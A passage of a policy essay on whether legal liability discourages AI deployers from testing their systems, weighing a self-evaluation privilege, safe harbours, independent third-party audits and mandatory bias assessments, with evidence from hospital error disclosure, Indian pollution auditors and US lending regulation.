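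Openness may also lead to fewer legal claims than lawyers fear. The University of Michigan's hospitals adopted a policy of telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims then fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient visits and other encounters. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan at the time, so the policy may explain only part of the drop. The result is still hard to reconcile with the belief that disclosure must lead to more lawsuits.

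### Proposals for reform

A general privilege for self-evaluation would be the most direct answer to the deterrence argument. If plaintiffs could never obtain a deployer's tests, ignoring a known defect would cost the deployer no more than ignoring an unknown one. In the model, the company would then test if it saw at least a 22 per cent chance of acting on the result. But a company that had already found a defect costing $3 million to fix would leave it unfixed, because ignoring it would cost only $2 million. Injured people would also lose access to what may be the only record of how the system failed. Congress reduced this problem for lenders by making their self-test privilege depend on corrective action, and any wider privilege should have the same condition.

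Safe harbours protect those who test from liability without hiding the results. They could protect outside researchers from being sued for probing a system in good faith. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Frontier AI Auditing* for safety researchers and auditors who follow established best practices. For deployers, a safe harbour could cap damages if they tested properly and fixed what they found. This would help most with tests after launch, when claims for past harm can outweigh the benefit of a fix. But a safe harbour may leave someone injured by a system with no one to sue, and Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours to avoid such a "liability gap". A deployer could also run only the minimum test that qualifies, particularly if legislators define the required steps before anyone knows which tests work. Capping only punitive damages would be easier to defend,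 since the injured person would still receive full compensation.

Third-party audits address a different weakness, which is that companies may test gently or describe the results generously. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to do the same. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. It compared pollution auditors hired by the plants with auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to checks. The second group was 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants they audited also cut their pollution. New York's law requires an independent auditor but lets the employer choose and pay one.

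Even an honest auditor depends on what the company allows. After the Hugging Face incident in July, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation of OpenAI's agents, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable.

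Deployers may need less access than this example suggests. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much data, computing power and access to a model's internal workings each one had. More data and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring the gap between two groups' results, but access was decisive in detecting a company that falsified its system's answers. The fairness experiment used 1,650 small models trained on artificial data, so it is only a rough guide to commercial hiring tools. Still, it suggests that an employer with thousands of applications could get a useful bias audit even if the vendor refused to reveal how its tool works.

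The argument that liability deters testing depends on companies having a choice about whether to test, which mandatory assessment removes. If every deployer has to test, a company can't gain an advantage by staying ignorant, and testing doesn't suggest that it suspected a problem. Some lawyers think California has come close to this without a formal mandate. One called its employment rules "a backdoor way of mandating a bias audit", according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* (2025). The same lawyer asked how employers were supposed to audit for racial bias if they had never asked applicants about race. Lenders had the same problem, and many began estimating race from surnames and addresses after their federal regulator published a paper on the method. A regulator can thus make testing less risky by indicating which methods it accepts,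 without granting immunity.

The main danger of a mandate is that companies produce documents instead of safer systems. Some of the lenders' staff said their employers ran some searches for fairer models mainly to have something to show the regulator. A former regulator said several companies rejected any alternative that reduced a model's performance at all. More detailed rules might prevent this, but they could also lock in outdated methods, such as removing one input at a time from a complex model. Regular inspection seems to matter more than the wording of the duty, but it is also what a new government can most easily withdraw. Even before the federal lending regulator changed its rules on disparate impact, it announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias cases based solely on statistics.
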